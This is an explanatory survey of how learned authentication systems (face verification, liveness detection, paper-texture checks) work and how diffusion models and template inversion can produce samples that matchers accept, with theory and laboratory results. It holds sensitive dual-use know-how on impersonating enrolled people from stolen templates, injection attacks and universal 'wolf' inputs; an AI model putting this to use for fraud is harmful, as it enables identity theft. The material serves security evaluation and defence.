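# Can diffusion models generate samples that learned authentication systems accept as genuine?

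## How learned authentication works and where a synthetic sample can enter

Authentication means checking a claim about who a person is or where an object came from. A phone checks its owner's face before unlocking, a bank checks a new customer's selfie and passport picture, and a drug company's inspector scans a carton to see whether it is counterfeit. Trained models now make many of these decisions. A system that relies on such a model to accept or reject a sample is a learned authenticator.

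Generative models produce the same kinds of images and signals that learned authentication systems examine. The most prominent are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a new image step by step. A synthetic sample is an input that comes wholly or partly from a generative model rather than from the real person or object. Whether a learned authenticator accepts one depends a good deal on where the sample enters the system and what the system checks from there on.

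### One face check from start to finish

Remote identity verification is a useful example because it has nearly every part that a learned authenticator can have. A person who wants to open an account photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and the system compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. Many services also read the document's electronic chip (*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, 2026). *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the contractor SAIC and the US Department of Homeland Security, divides such systems into three subsystems, which validate the document, match the faces, and look for attempts to fool the camera.

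The check starts when the phone's camera records the selfie, often after the app has confirmed that the face is centred and large enough. Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, then tests whether the camera is facing a live person or a print, a screen or a mask. Passive PAD uses the image or video the camera has already taken. Active PAD requires the user to do something in real time, such as blink or turn the head.

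The system also has to reduce the face to something it can compare. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) describe the usual sequence in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*. A detector finds the face and draws a box around it, and an alignment step moves the eyes, nose and mouth into standard positions. In FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors. A deep neural network then turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. Training pushes templates of the same person close together and templates of different people apart.

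The matcher compares two templates, here one from the selfie and one from the document portrait. Many matchers use cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow in a space of many dimensions and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For templates a and b it is

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

and the matcher accepts the pair if s reaches a threshold. The vendor or operator chooses that threshold in advance and normally keeps it the same for everyone.

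The last stage is the decision, which may take more than one comparison. In *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the certification rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login technology, each attempt ends in a comparison, and a transaction of one or more attempts ends in an accept or a reject. For example, a reader may ask for a second touch within the same transaction because the finger was wet.

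Everything described so far is verification, a one-to-one comparison with a claimed identity. Identification compares one sample with many stored templates, which gives a false match more chances to occur. Letting a user enrol two fingers and use either has the same effect on a small scale, and the FIDO Alliance estimates that it roughly doubles the chance of a false accept.

Authentication of physical objects goes through similar stages. Nakra, Wu and Wong (2024), in *SoK*, survey systems that recognise an individual carton or sheet of paper by its microscopic surface texture, which forms when wet fibres tangle at random during manufacture. Such a random structure is called a physically unclonable function. The manufacturer photographs or scans a patch of the paper, extracts a map of its tiny slopes and stores it as the template. Later, a distributor photographs the same patch, and the system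 accepts the product if the new map is close enough to the template. Nakra and colleagues write that diffusion models "may conceivably" produce features that pass such a check, but they do not demonstrate this.

### Looking genuine and matching

Presentation attack detection (PAD) checks whether a sample looks like a genuine capture of a live person or an original object, while the matcher checks whether it resembles one particular enrolled person or object. A stranger's genuine selfie passes PAD but fails the match. A good print of the account holder's photograph may match very well and still fail PAD.

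A matcher cannot also perform PAD. Kilany and Mahfouz describe the aim of face verification as reducing the differences among pictures of one person while sharpening the differences between people. A network trained this way learns to disregard lighting, pose and expression, and little in its training rewards retaining the fine texture that a forensic examiner would use to recognise a print or a generated picture. A high matching score is therefore weak evidence that a camera ever photographed the person.

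Research on synthetic samples often conflates whether a sample looks genuine with whether it matches a particular person. If people or detection software cannot tell generated faces from photographs, the faces may still match no account, because they can depict nobody in particular. A matcher could also, in principle, accept a generated face as a given person even if no human would take it for a photograph, so a high acceptance rate does not show that the faces look genuine.

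The importance of each question depends on the application. Document validation mostly tests whether a card looks genuine, because the system seldom has a stored template of that individual card. Authentication of copy detection patterns, which are dense printed patterns that lose detail when copied, also mostly tests whether the pattern looks genuine. Authentication of paper surfaces relies almost entirely on the match because, as Nakra and colleagues point out, no liveness test suits an inanimate material.

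### Error rates and the cost of five tries

A matcher can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people or objects that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine comparisons that it wrongly rejects. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency NIST's rules for proving identity and logging in to online services, explains that both errors are unavoidable because sensors are noisy and people present themselves differently each time, so a system needs a threshold for how much difference to tolerate. A stricter threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Designers usually favour a low FMR, since a genuine user can try again.

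Many papers use "false acceptance rate" (FAR) to mean FMR. The FIDO Alliance measures the false accept rate over whole transactions, so a system that allows several attempts per transaction can have a higher FAR than its single-comparison FMR.

Testers estimate both measures using "zero-effort" impostors, people who present their own face or finger against someone else's template. The FIDO Alliance warns that the resulting figures give no information about how a product behaves under a dedicated attack. Because of this limitation, NIST permits a biometric at login only together with a physical device that the user holds.

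For deliberate attacks on a matcher, researchers report an attack success rate, the share of synthetic samples that the matcher accepts at a stated threshold. Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, define it as the fraction of generated faces that a recognition model successfully recognises, with each model's threshold set at an FMR of 1%. An attack success rate means little without the FMR at which it was measured. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) sets its thresholds at the equal error rate, the point where FMR and FNMR coincide on a validation set. The FMR at that point may range from a small fraction of a percent on easy pictures to several percent on hard ones, so a reader needs to know it to compare the two studies' success rates.

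Even a useless attack succeeds sometimes, and more often with more tries. Suppose that an impostor does nothing clever and gets five independent tries, each with a chance of success equal to the FMR. The chance that all five fail is (1 − FMR)⁵, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − FMR)⁵.

At a false match rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false match in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. At 1%, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Five attempts is realistic, since the FIDO Alliance limits remote face verification to five transactions, and NIST permits five consecutive failures at login before a delay begins, or ten if the system has adequate presentation attack detection.

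| FMR per try | One try | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1% (1 in 100) | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

In practice, tries are seldom independent. Five selfies of one stranger resemble each other, so if the first fails, the rest will probably fail too. The true chance that at least one is accepted is therefore lower than the formula gives, and it is at most five times the FMR however the tries are related.

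These figures are the baseline for judging any reported success rate. If a matcher accepts at least one of five generated faces for 5% of targets, the FMR determines how much that result means. At an FMR of 1%, five random strangers' faces would do about as well. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the level NIST requires, 5% would be about a hundred times the rate for random strangers.

Han and colleagues provide a baseline of this sort. They generated five images per template, and in one condition they gave the generator templates from a recognition model other than its own, without the translation step that their method adds. Average acceptance rates were still between 5.3% and 7.5%, depending on the source of the templates. If those percentages count single images, as the definition suggests, chance is 1%, and the excess may arise because faces from a single generator resemble each other more than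 photographs of strangers do. If a target instead counted as matched when any of its five images was accepted, chance would be 4.9%, close to the baseline. Either way, this baseline is a better comparison for the method's headline success rate than zero.

PAD has its own pair of error rates, usually defined as in ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing it. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that PAD passes as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it flags as attacks.

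Testers compute the APCER separately for each "species" of fake, meaning a class of fakes with a common production method, because an average across species can hide a weakness. ISO/IEC give the example of two systems tested on ten species. The first detects 90% of attacks overall, catching every fake from nine species and none from the tenth. The second detects 85% of the fakes from each species. The second system is more secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets past the first every time. If something prevents attackers from using that species, the first system is more secure.

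Attack error rates generalize less well than false match rates (FMRs). A tester measuring an FMR can recruit a representative group of people and expect much the same result from another such group. Nobody can draw a representative sample of all possible fakes, and a more skilled tester may get a higher APCER with the same materials. ISO/IEC caution that different laboratories will not necessarily reproduce each other's figures.

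The BPCER is the share of genuine presentations that PAD wrongly flags as attacks, and it can vary widely with capture conditions. Howard and colleagues ran selfies from 634 volunteers, taken on three models of phone, through nine commercial passive PAD products. The vendors had configured the products to flag about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, seven of the nine stayed under 3% on every phone, but in dim light only one did. One product flagged almost nobody in office light but 66% of genuine users on one phone in dim light. The study included no attacks, so it gives no APCER. A low BPCER alone doesn't show that a product detects attacks, since a product that passed every sample would have a BPCER of zero.

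The relevant measure for a test of the whole system is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts. To be accepted, a fake must both get past presentation attack detection (PAD) and match the target's enrolled reference.

### How a diffusion model makes a sample

A diffusion model learns from pictures that its makers have deliberately spoiled. During training, a fixed procedure adds a little random noise to a real image, then a little more, and continues until only noise remains. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, calls this the forward process. In the most common version, one step is

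z_t = √(1 − β_t) · z_(t−1) + √β_t · ε,

where z_(t−1) is the picture so far, ε is fresh random noise, and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise to add. A neural network then learns to go the other way. Given a noisy picture and the number of the step, it estimates the noise in it, and the training procedure can correct each estimate because it knows exactly what noise it added. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe this as a series of small denoising tasks that together teach a model to turn noise back into data.

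To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. At each step, the network predicts the mean and spread of a slightly cleaner version, and the procedure draws that version at random from the resulting distribution (*Evolvable Conditional Diffusion*, 2025). Runs that start from different noise therefore produce different images, all of the general type the model saw in training.

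Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator than diffusion models, consist of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random list of numbers into an image in a single pass, and the discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real ones. *Evolvable Conditional Diffusion* credits diffusion models with advantages over GANs in computer vision and several other fields. The difference in training is relevant to authentication because a GAN's generator is trained from the beginning against a learned detector of fakes, whereas a basic diffusion model learns only to remove noise.

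Without conditioning, a diffusion model generates whatever face the noise leads to. Conditioning steers the output by giving the network extra information, such as a text description, along with the noisy picture. The network learns to remove noise in a way that fits that information. Guidance, which Lai and colleagues treat at length, is a family of techniques for controlling the output during generation.

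Many current image generators are latent diffusion models. A separate network compresses the image into a much smaller grid of numbers. The diffusion model adds and removes noise on this grid instead of on the pixels, and a decoder expands the finished grid into a full-size picture. The main benefit is less computation, and a side effect is that the finest detail comes from the decoder and not from the denoising.

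Diffusion models can be conditioned on a face template instead of text, which connects them to matchers. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) describes IDiff-Face, a latent diffusion model for producing artificial training data, in which features from a face recognition network influence the noise estimate at every step. The random noise varies the picture while the features keep the identity consistent. *Face inpainting with Identity Preserving Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a model whose training also rewards closeness between the template it was conditioned on and the template that a recognition network extracts from the generated picture.

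A diffusion model can follow an identity as well as a general look because denoising teaches it what photographs of faces look like, and the template teaches it what sets one face apart. The template uses the same sort of numbers that a matcher compares. GANs can also carry an identity. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) notes that some artificial face collections take their identities from points in a GAN's internal space and others from the template space of a recognition model. It treats the identity signal as a channel through which real people's identities can leak into artificial faces, separate from leakage from the generator's training pictures.

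A generator guided by one recognition model's templates may produce images that match better under that model than under any other, so a fair test needs a matcher that played no part in making the image. *From Measurement to Mitigation* tests each reconstructed face with a different recognition model from the one that produced the template.

### Presentation and injection

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a print, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, someone feeds a fake into the data path, bypassing the real sensor. NIST places injection between the capture point, such as a phone, and the component that does the comparison, such as a server. Synthetic samples can enter either way. For example, an attacker can show a camera a generated face on a screen or substitute a file for the camera's output.

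When a fake is shown to a camera, the print or screen adds texture, glare and edges that PAD can look for. An injected file need not contain any of these, so a PAD model trained only on prints, screens and masks may miss it. NIST still credits PAD with some protection, because injected media must also get past it, but adds that PAD cannot cover every case and that biometric comparison alone does not prevent such attacks. Injection attack detection (IAD) instead judges whether the data came from the expected sensor. The ISO/IEC testing standard covers only attacks at the capture device, while a separate European document, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, excludes presentation testing.

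Much laboratory work involves neither PAD nor IAD, because the researchers send image files straight to a matcher. Han and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who holds a stolen template and can insert a reconstructed image into the target system, and then count matches. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a template reveals about a person's identity, which was their main concern, but it omits the document check, PAD, IAD and any limit on attempts.

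How much the omission matters depends on the other checks. For a single attempt, the success rate against a whole system is the share of samples that match, multiplied by the share of those matching samples that pass everything else. In a hypothetical case where a matcher accepts 80% of the generated faces and the remaining checks pass 5% of those, the system accepts 4%. A separate PAD test on other fakes can't supply the 5% figure, because the images that match best may be easier or harder to catch than average. A matcher-only result is therefore an upper bound on the success rate of those particular samples, at that threshold, in a system with that matcher. The system's actual success rate is zero if PAD or IAD catches all the matching samples, and equals the matcher-only result if neither check exists.

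### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theoretical results can establish limits that hold for every possible detector or forger, but only under assumptions that may not fit real cameras and fraudsters. They also cannot show how close a particular product comes to those limits.

Laboratory experiments give quantitative results, and researchers can fix the FMR, change one factor at a time and let others repeat the work. Most are what Howard and colleagues call technology tests, which run algorithms on a fixed collection of samples. These tests are cheap, but the collection may not reflect the lighting, devices and behaviour in real use. Public collections are also less reliable for judging commercial products, because developers can train on them and then score better than they would on new data.

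Scenario tests have volunteers use real devices in a simulated application, as Howard and colleagues did with 634 participants, while operational tests examine a system in actual service. Both reflect real use more closely, but they cost more and are harder to repeat. They also tend to include fewer kinds of attack, because a tester has to make each fake and present it many times.

Fraud cases show that someone got past a real system with all its checks running. They rarely include the number of failed attempts, so they usually give no success rate, and investigators do not always establish whether the fake came from a generative model or was an ordinary edited photograph. Business surveys cover many more organisations, but they record what respondents noticed or believed, and respondents may never have noticed a fake that passed every check.

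## What theory says about telling synthetic samples from genuine ones

Statistics can put limits on how well any authenticator could do. Genuine samples follow one probability distribution, in which some pictures of a person are common and others are rare or impossible, and synthetic samples follow another. The authenticator must decide which distribution produced a given sample. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test, and it gets harder as the distributions overlap more.

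### A floor under the acceptance of fakes

The usual measure of overlap between the genuine and synthetic distributions is the total variation distance (TV). It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible samples, between the probability that a genuine sample falls in the set and the probability that a synthetic one does. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same sample.

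An authenticator's decision rule amounts to such a set, namely the samples it accepts. Genuine samples fall in it with probability 1 − FNMR, where FNMR here counts every wrongful rejection, including those by PAD. Synthetic samples can fall short of that probability by at most TV. So, whatever the rule,

share of fakes accepted ≥ (1 − FNMR) − TV.

If a system wrongly rejects 2% of genuine samples and TV is 0.3, at least 0.98 − 0.3 = 0.68, or 68%, of the fakes pass. Better training or more computing power cannot lower this minimum. The operator can lower it only by rejecting more genuine users, and even at an FNMR of 20%, at least 50% of the fakes pass. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, uses Le Cam's lemma to derive an equivalent inequality, that the share of fakes a detector catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV.

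The floor gives no useful guarantee when TV is close to 1, though a badly designed authenticator may still accept every fake. Nobody can calculate TV for photographs of faces, because nobody has a formula for the distributions. Experiments can only show that TV is at least a certain size. If a detector catches 90% of fakes while flagging 5% of genuine pictures, for example, TV is at least 0.85. If a detector fails, TV may still be large, because a better detector might succeed.

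Researchers have argued over how pessimistic this should make anyone, mostly about machine-written text. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024), a review, reports a bound by Sadasivan and colleagues on a detector's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.3, the best possible score is about 0.76, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that even the best detectors get much worse as models learn to imitate human writing. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replies that a detector may see several samples from one source. If TV is δ for one sample, then for n independent samples it is at least 1 − 2·exp(−nδ²/2). With δ = 0.3, TV is therefore at least 0.79 for fifty samples and 0.98 for a hundred. This argument holds whenever δ is above zero, but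 a bank can't realistically collect fifty independent selfies from a new customer.

### Information about the target

If a generator perfectly reproduced the distribution of selfies across a population, its samples would have zero TV distance from real selfies, and PAD could do no better than guess. But its faces would match a given account only at about the FMR. Impersonating someone requires enough information about that person to approximate the distribution of their pictures, given what the system has on file.

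*Authentication theory and hypothesis testing* (Maurer, 2000) uses the statistical view to derive lower bounds on an opponent's chance of cheating when two parties exchange messages. Maurer's earlier overview, *Information-Theoretic Cryptography* (1999), gives a simple case in which two parties share a secret key and an opponent who has not yet seen any message tries to pass off a forgery. The opponent can succeed with probability at least 2^(−I), where I is the mutual information between the key and a genuine authenticated message, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

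In biometrics, the stored template acts as the key and the fresh sample as the message, so the same reasoning limits how low the FMR can go. A system that never rejected a genuine user and kept its FMR to 1 in 10,000 would need at least 13.3 bits of mutual information between sample and template, because 2^(−13.3) is about 1 in 10,000.

That calculation assumes an impostor who knows nothing about the target. Ferrante, Laurenti and colleagues, in *On the Error Region for Channel Estimation Based Physical Layer Authentication*, drop that assumption for radio links, where a receiver recognises a transmitter by how the surroundings distort its signal. The eavesdropper in their model has measurements that correlate with the genuine ones, and they derive the forgery strategy that makes the bound on the receiver's errors tightest. They assume she can make the receiver measure anything she chooses,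 so she is limited only by what she knows.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Secret-Key Agreement by NOT Authenticated Public Discussion* (Maurer, 1997) shows how much information an opponent needs to impersonate someone in one model. A satellite broadcasts random bits, and Alice, Bob and the opponent Eve each receive a copy with some errors. Alice identifies herself to Bob by sending part of her copy. If Eve's copy has no more errors than Alice's, Eve can add errors until hers has exactly the same statistics, and Bob cannot tell them apart. If Eve's copy has more errors, her chance of deceiving Bob shrinks exponentially with the number of bits he checks.

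If Alice and Bob each have 5% of their bits wrong and Eve has 10%, Alice's bits disagree with Bob's 9.5% of the time and with Eve's 14% of the time. Chance often hides this difference over a hundred bits, but almost never over ten thousand. The analogy with faces is loose, but it suggests that the right question is whether the impersonator's material describes the target as well as a fresh selfie from the target would.

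### A game between an authenticator and an impersonator

*Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund et al., 2020) models this question as a game and solves part of it. A person enrols with k pictures, and m other pictures of them leak to an impersonator. At login the system requires n pictures, which either the person or the impersonator supplies. The authenticator sees the enrolled and presented pictures but not the leaked ones, and the impersonator sees only the leaked ones. Both know the statistics of how people differ and how pictures of one person vary.

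The authenticator commits to a rule, and the impersonator then chooses the best attack against it. The score is the authenticator's accuracy when half of all attempts are genuine, so random guessing scores 50%. Earlier games, such as the one in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013), limited how far an attacker could alter a sample. Mor and colleagues limit only what the impersonator knows, arguing that generative models had become too good for any other restriction to be realistic.

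They proved that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The best impersonator brings the distribution of presented pictures, given the enrolled ones, as close as possible to the genuine distribution, as measured by twice the total variation distance (TV). The best authenticator accepts whenever the pictures are more likely under the genuine distribution than under the impersonator's. Its accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, with TV averaged over possible enrolments, so a TV of 0.3 gives 65% accuracy.

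If at least as many pictures have leaked as the system requires (m ≥ n), accuracy is 50%, because the impersonator can present the leaked pictures themselves, which are genuine pictures of the right person. A generative model is useful only when the system requires more pictures than have leaked.

For that case Mor and colleagues found an exact solution only when the data are Gaussian. Each picture is then a list of d numbers scattered around an average that represents the person's identity. The best authenticator compares the average of the presented pictures with the average of the enrolled ones and accepts if they are close. As n grows, the average of a genuine user's pictures gets closer to the one that represents their identity. The impersonator has only an estimate of the identity from m pictures, and generating more pictures does not improve that estimate. Mor and colleagues' formula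 gives the following values.

| Leaked (m) | Required (n) | Enrolled (k) | Numbers per picture (d) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | any | any | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 88% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 62% |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 98% |

The dimension d matters so much because small errors in many separate numbers add up to a clear signal. Mor and colleagues find this encouraging for faces and voices, which are high-dimensional. Some caution seems right, since neighbouring pixels vary together and nobody knows how many independent numbers are needed to describe a face picture. Mor and colleagues were surprised by the result in the fifth row, where the authenticator does better than chance even though the impersonator has more pictures.

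The distinction between m ≥ n and m < n is also less sharp than it looks. *Sample Amplification* (2019) showed that a set of genuine samples can sometimes be turned into a larger one that passes for independent draws, even when there are too few samples to learn the distribution. *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification* (Axelrod, Garg and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to a large class of distributions. The Gaussian game is similar. With d = 100, a hundred leaked pictures and unlimited enrolled ones, an authenticator that requires 101 pictures is right 51% of the time and one that requires 110 is right 63% of the time, so requiring slightly more pictures than have leaked helps very little.

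Mor and colleagues also trained neural networks as impersonator and authenticator on faces from VoxCeleb2, a collection of videos of people talking. The impersonator had one leaked picture of its target, and the authenticator compared five submitted pictures with five enrolled ones. ArcFace, then a leading face matcher, was right 99.8% of the time against real pictures of random other people, 59.8% when the impersonator repeated the leaked picture, and 52.6% when the trained impersonator generated new pictures from it. The new authenticator scored 89.7%, 83.7% and 82.2%, so it was less accurate against random people but much more accurate against the other two attacks. It was trained and tested against the same kind of impersonator, so an unfamiliar generator could well do better. The generator was also an adversarially trained network from before diffusion models became common.

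### Fresh challenges and secrets

The result for m ≥ n assumes that the leaked pictures show what the system requires. If the system picks a random movement or lighting pattern at login, old pictures won't match it, and the impersonator must produce a response that the target never gave. In Maurer's terms, Eve now has to simulate the response to each possible challenge. She therefore needs more information, though a generator that can render a face in any pose from one photograph removes much of the protection this gives. A later section covers experiments on whether challenge-response works in practice.

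A secret key helps more because, unlike a face, it is not revealed in photographs, but it protects less with repeated use. Maurer's 1999 overview gives the cheating probability for n messages under one key of H bits as at least 2^(−H/(n+1)). For a 128-bit key, this lower bound is 2^(−64) after one message and 1 in 256 after fifteen. It applies to opponents with unlimited computing power. Ordinary digital signatures remain secure for far more messages because forging them requires solving a hard computational problem. *Authentication over Noisy Channels* (2008) shows that if the opponent receives only a noisy version of each transmission, suitable coding can limit how much of the key leaks and keep her chance of success from rising as she observes more messages. A face has neither protection, since every clear photograph gives an impersonator more information.

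### The best single input against many users

Everything so far concerns the best possible authenticator. A real matcher may also accept inputs that look nothing like a genuine sample. *Wolf Attack Probability* (Une, Otsuka and Imai, 2007) studies wolves, which are inputs that match several people's templates. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the largest share of all templates that any single input, human or not, matches at the chosen threshold. The FMR is the average share over human inputs, so it cannot exceed the WAP and may be far below it.

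The first example from Une and colleagues is a fingerprint matcher that compares minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, and accepts a print if 25 of them agree. Ratha and colleagues had estimated that a random forgery with 40 minutiae would match a 40-minutia template with a probability of about 2^(−80). Une and colleagues let the number of minutiae in the forgery vary. The probability peaked at about 2^(−21), or one in two million, for an input with a minutia at every possible position. When the matcher required only ten minutiae to agree, the peak was about 57%. Ratha and colleagues had already pointed out that a system could easily reject such crowded prints, so a product containing this matcher would not necessarily have the same weakness.

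In their other, more extreme example, a finger-vein matcher labelled each pixel as vein, background or ambiguous, and counted only clear contradictions between vein and background. An input that was ambiguous everywhere contradicted nothing, so it matched every template at every threshold. Une and colleagues found this universal wolf for the matching step alone, not for the whole system, which first extracts the vein pattern from an infrared image.

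A wolf can have a TV of 1 from genuine samples and still pass, because the matcher never checks whether its input is plausible. Finding one requires information about the algorithm but not about the victim. With an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and a WAP of 1%, five tries with wolves could succeed up to 5% of the time, compared with 0.05% for ordinary impostors. Une and colleagues proved that a set of wolves covering every user must contain at least 1/WAP inputs, which is 100 here. Generating master fingerprints, which a later section covers, is a practical way to search for wolves.

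Testing can give only a lower bound on a neural matcher's WAP, because testers can try only some inputs and a stronger wolf may remain. WAP also leaves out attackers who know something about the victim. *Authentication With a Guessing Adversary* (Naghibi, Oechtering and Skoglund, 2015) includes them. It derives how fast the average number of guesses needed to impersonate someone grows with the length of the measurement, with and without side information related to the enrolled data.

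### Where real systems depart from the assumptions

Mor and colleagues' game assumes that both players know the distributions. With faces, both have to learn the distributions from examples, and the authenticator's training set may not include the phones, lighting or generators it will encounter. The solution for Gaussian distributions requires knowing exactly how pictures of one person vary, and finding an exact solution for other distributions remains an open problem.

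The assumption that both sides play optimally is also doubtful. A real fraudster usually does worse than the best impersonator, and ArcFace's results show that an ordinary matcher can fall far short of the best authenticator. A particular product could therefore do better or worse than the equilibrium accuracy, depending on whether the fraudster or the matcher makes more mistakes.

Of the theory's assumptions, independence between samples probably fails most badly. A hundred video frames share the same face, lighting and background, so they may provide little more information than one picture. Requiring more samples than have leaked then gives less security than the theory predicts. Mor and colleagues, whose VoxCeleb2 pictures came from videos, name dependent samples as an important case for future work. Dependence can also help the defender, since a genuine video has regularities from frame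 to frame that a generator must reproduce.

The game also assumes that the impersonator can't see the enrolled pictures. But in remote identity checks the reference is often the portrait on a document, which a thief may hold, and Han and colleagues start from a stolen template. An impersonator who has the reference can produce an image closer to it than a genuine user's new selfie would be, so a test of similarity alone gives no protection against this.

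## Laboratory tests of face matchers with generated faces

A thief who copies the database of a face recognition system usually gets templates instead of photographs. Template inversion reconstructs a face image from a template, and if a matcher accepts the image as the enrolled person, the thief may be able to log in as that person, who cannot change their face. Operators store templates partly because people can't see a face in a list of 512 numbers, and many people once considered a stolen template fairly harmless.

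*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017), an early study of templates from deep neural networks, considers both presenting the reconstructed face to the sensor and injecting it digitally. The inversion experiments below all used image files, so their success rates measure only how often the matcher accepted the image.

### What the attacker holds

Han and colleagues assume that the attacker has a stolen template and can query the recognition model that produced it, submitting any image and seeing the resulting template. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internal workings. This is plausible when a vendor sells its model as a software kit or an online service. *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel, 2024) and *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) make the same assumptions.

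*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mainly tests an attacker who has a complete copy of the recognition model, but also tests one who can only query it. After 20,000 queries in the query-only attack, a different matcher could recognise about 40% of the people, and this share rose little beyond 100,000 queries. Login limits would stop an attacker from sending that many queries to a live service, but not to a privately run copy of the software.

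### Ordinary and privacy-preserving models

Each recognition model represents faces in its own way, so a face generator that takes one model's templates produces the wrong person when given another's. Han and colleagues trained a small network to translate templates between the two models and passed the translated templates to an existing diffusion model.

The test used 1,000 images of people who were absent from the translator's training data. The templates came from two ordinary recognition models and four privacy-preserving ones. The generated faces were run through four openly available matchers, MobileFace, ElasticFace, GhostFaceNet and ArcFace, each with its threshold set at an FMR of 1%. The table gives the share of generated faces accepted, averaged over the four matchers. MAP2V is an earlier inversion method that uses a GAN.

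| Model that made the template | Type | Diffusion, no translation | MAP2V (GAN) | Diffusion with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | ordinary | 7.5% | 77.9% | 83.7% |
| IR152 | ordinary | 6.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| DCTDP | privacy-preserving | 5.6% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| HFCF | privacy-preserving | 7.1% | 28.0% | 83.1% |
| PartialFace | privacy-preserving | 5.5% | 77.2% | 83.9% |
| MinusFace | privacy-preserving | 5.3% | 20.2% | 67.6% |

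The matchers accepted eleven to fifteen times as many faces with translation as without it, so chance cannot explain the result. The averages combine matchers with very different acceptance rates. MobileFace accepted 99.5% of the generated faces for templates from PartialFace, while GhostFaceNet accepted 44.5% for templates from MinusFace.

The privacy-preserving models gave little protection because they conceal the picture on its way to the recognition system, for instance by converting it into frequency components, but do not protect the template. Two pictures of one person must still produce similar templates, so the template still carries the identity. Only MinusFace was clearly harder to invert than the ordinary models. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests, where the most resistant of four models was FaceNet, which was the oldest and had no special protection.

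These attacks do not require diffusion models. MAP2V came within six or seven points of the diffusion method on four of the six models, and on 500 smaller, lower-quality photographs it did slightly better, at 65.0% against 63.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that an older convolutional network, which turns a template directly into a picture, matched their diffusion method almost exactly (95.0% against 94.7%) when the templates came from ArcFace. However, the network's images were too small and blurred to be convincing photographs. The template supplies the identity, and diffusion seems mainly to add realism, which matters when something other than a matcher examines the face. Diffusion also has a speed advantage that matters for a whole stolen database, since Han and colleagues needed under three seconds per face, compared with nearly two minutes for MAP2V.

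### Another matcher and another photograph

Wang and colleagues reconstruct faces by adjusting the noise from which a diffusion model starts, so that the attacked face matcher gives the image a higher score. In a crude version, which continues until the score is high, the attacked model accepted nearly every image, but other models accepted 16 to 28 percentage points fewer. In the finished method, which stops the adjustment early, the gap was 4 to 9 points.

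The results also depend on which photograph the reconstruction is compared with. The easiest test uses the photograph from which the template came. A harder one uses other photographs of the same person, as would happen if a thief used a template stolen from a gym to impersonate that person at a bank. Wang and colleagues report both, using ten photographs of each of 100 people from each of two public collections, LFW and CelebA-HQ. They averaged the results over four recognition models, always including the one under attack, which raises the averages. Without that model, the figures for other photographs on LFW are as follows.

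| Attacked model | Average with the attacked model | Average of the three others |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 94.7% | 93.1% |
| DCTDP | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| PartialFace | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| FaceNet | 74.5% | 66.5% |

Genuine photographs matched about 99% of the time in this setting and randomly generated faces about 1% or less, so the reconstructions' match rate was much closer to that of genuine photographs. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation because only eight of the 100 people appeared in the generator's training set, in 26 of its 30,000 pictures.

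People also recognised the faces in a small test. Ten participants compared reconstructions with photographs and judged a reconstruction and its target to be the same person in 71.5% of cases. When asked to pick the target from three similar-looking candidates, they were right about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

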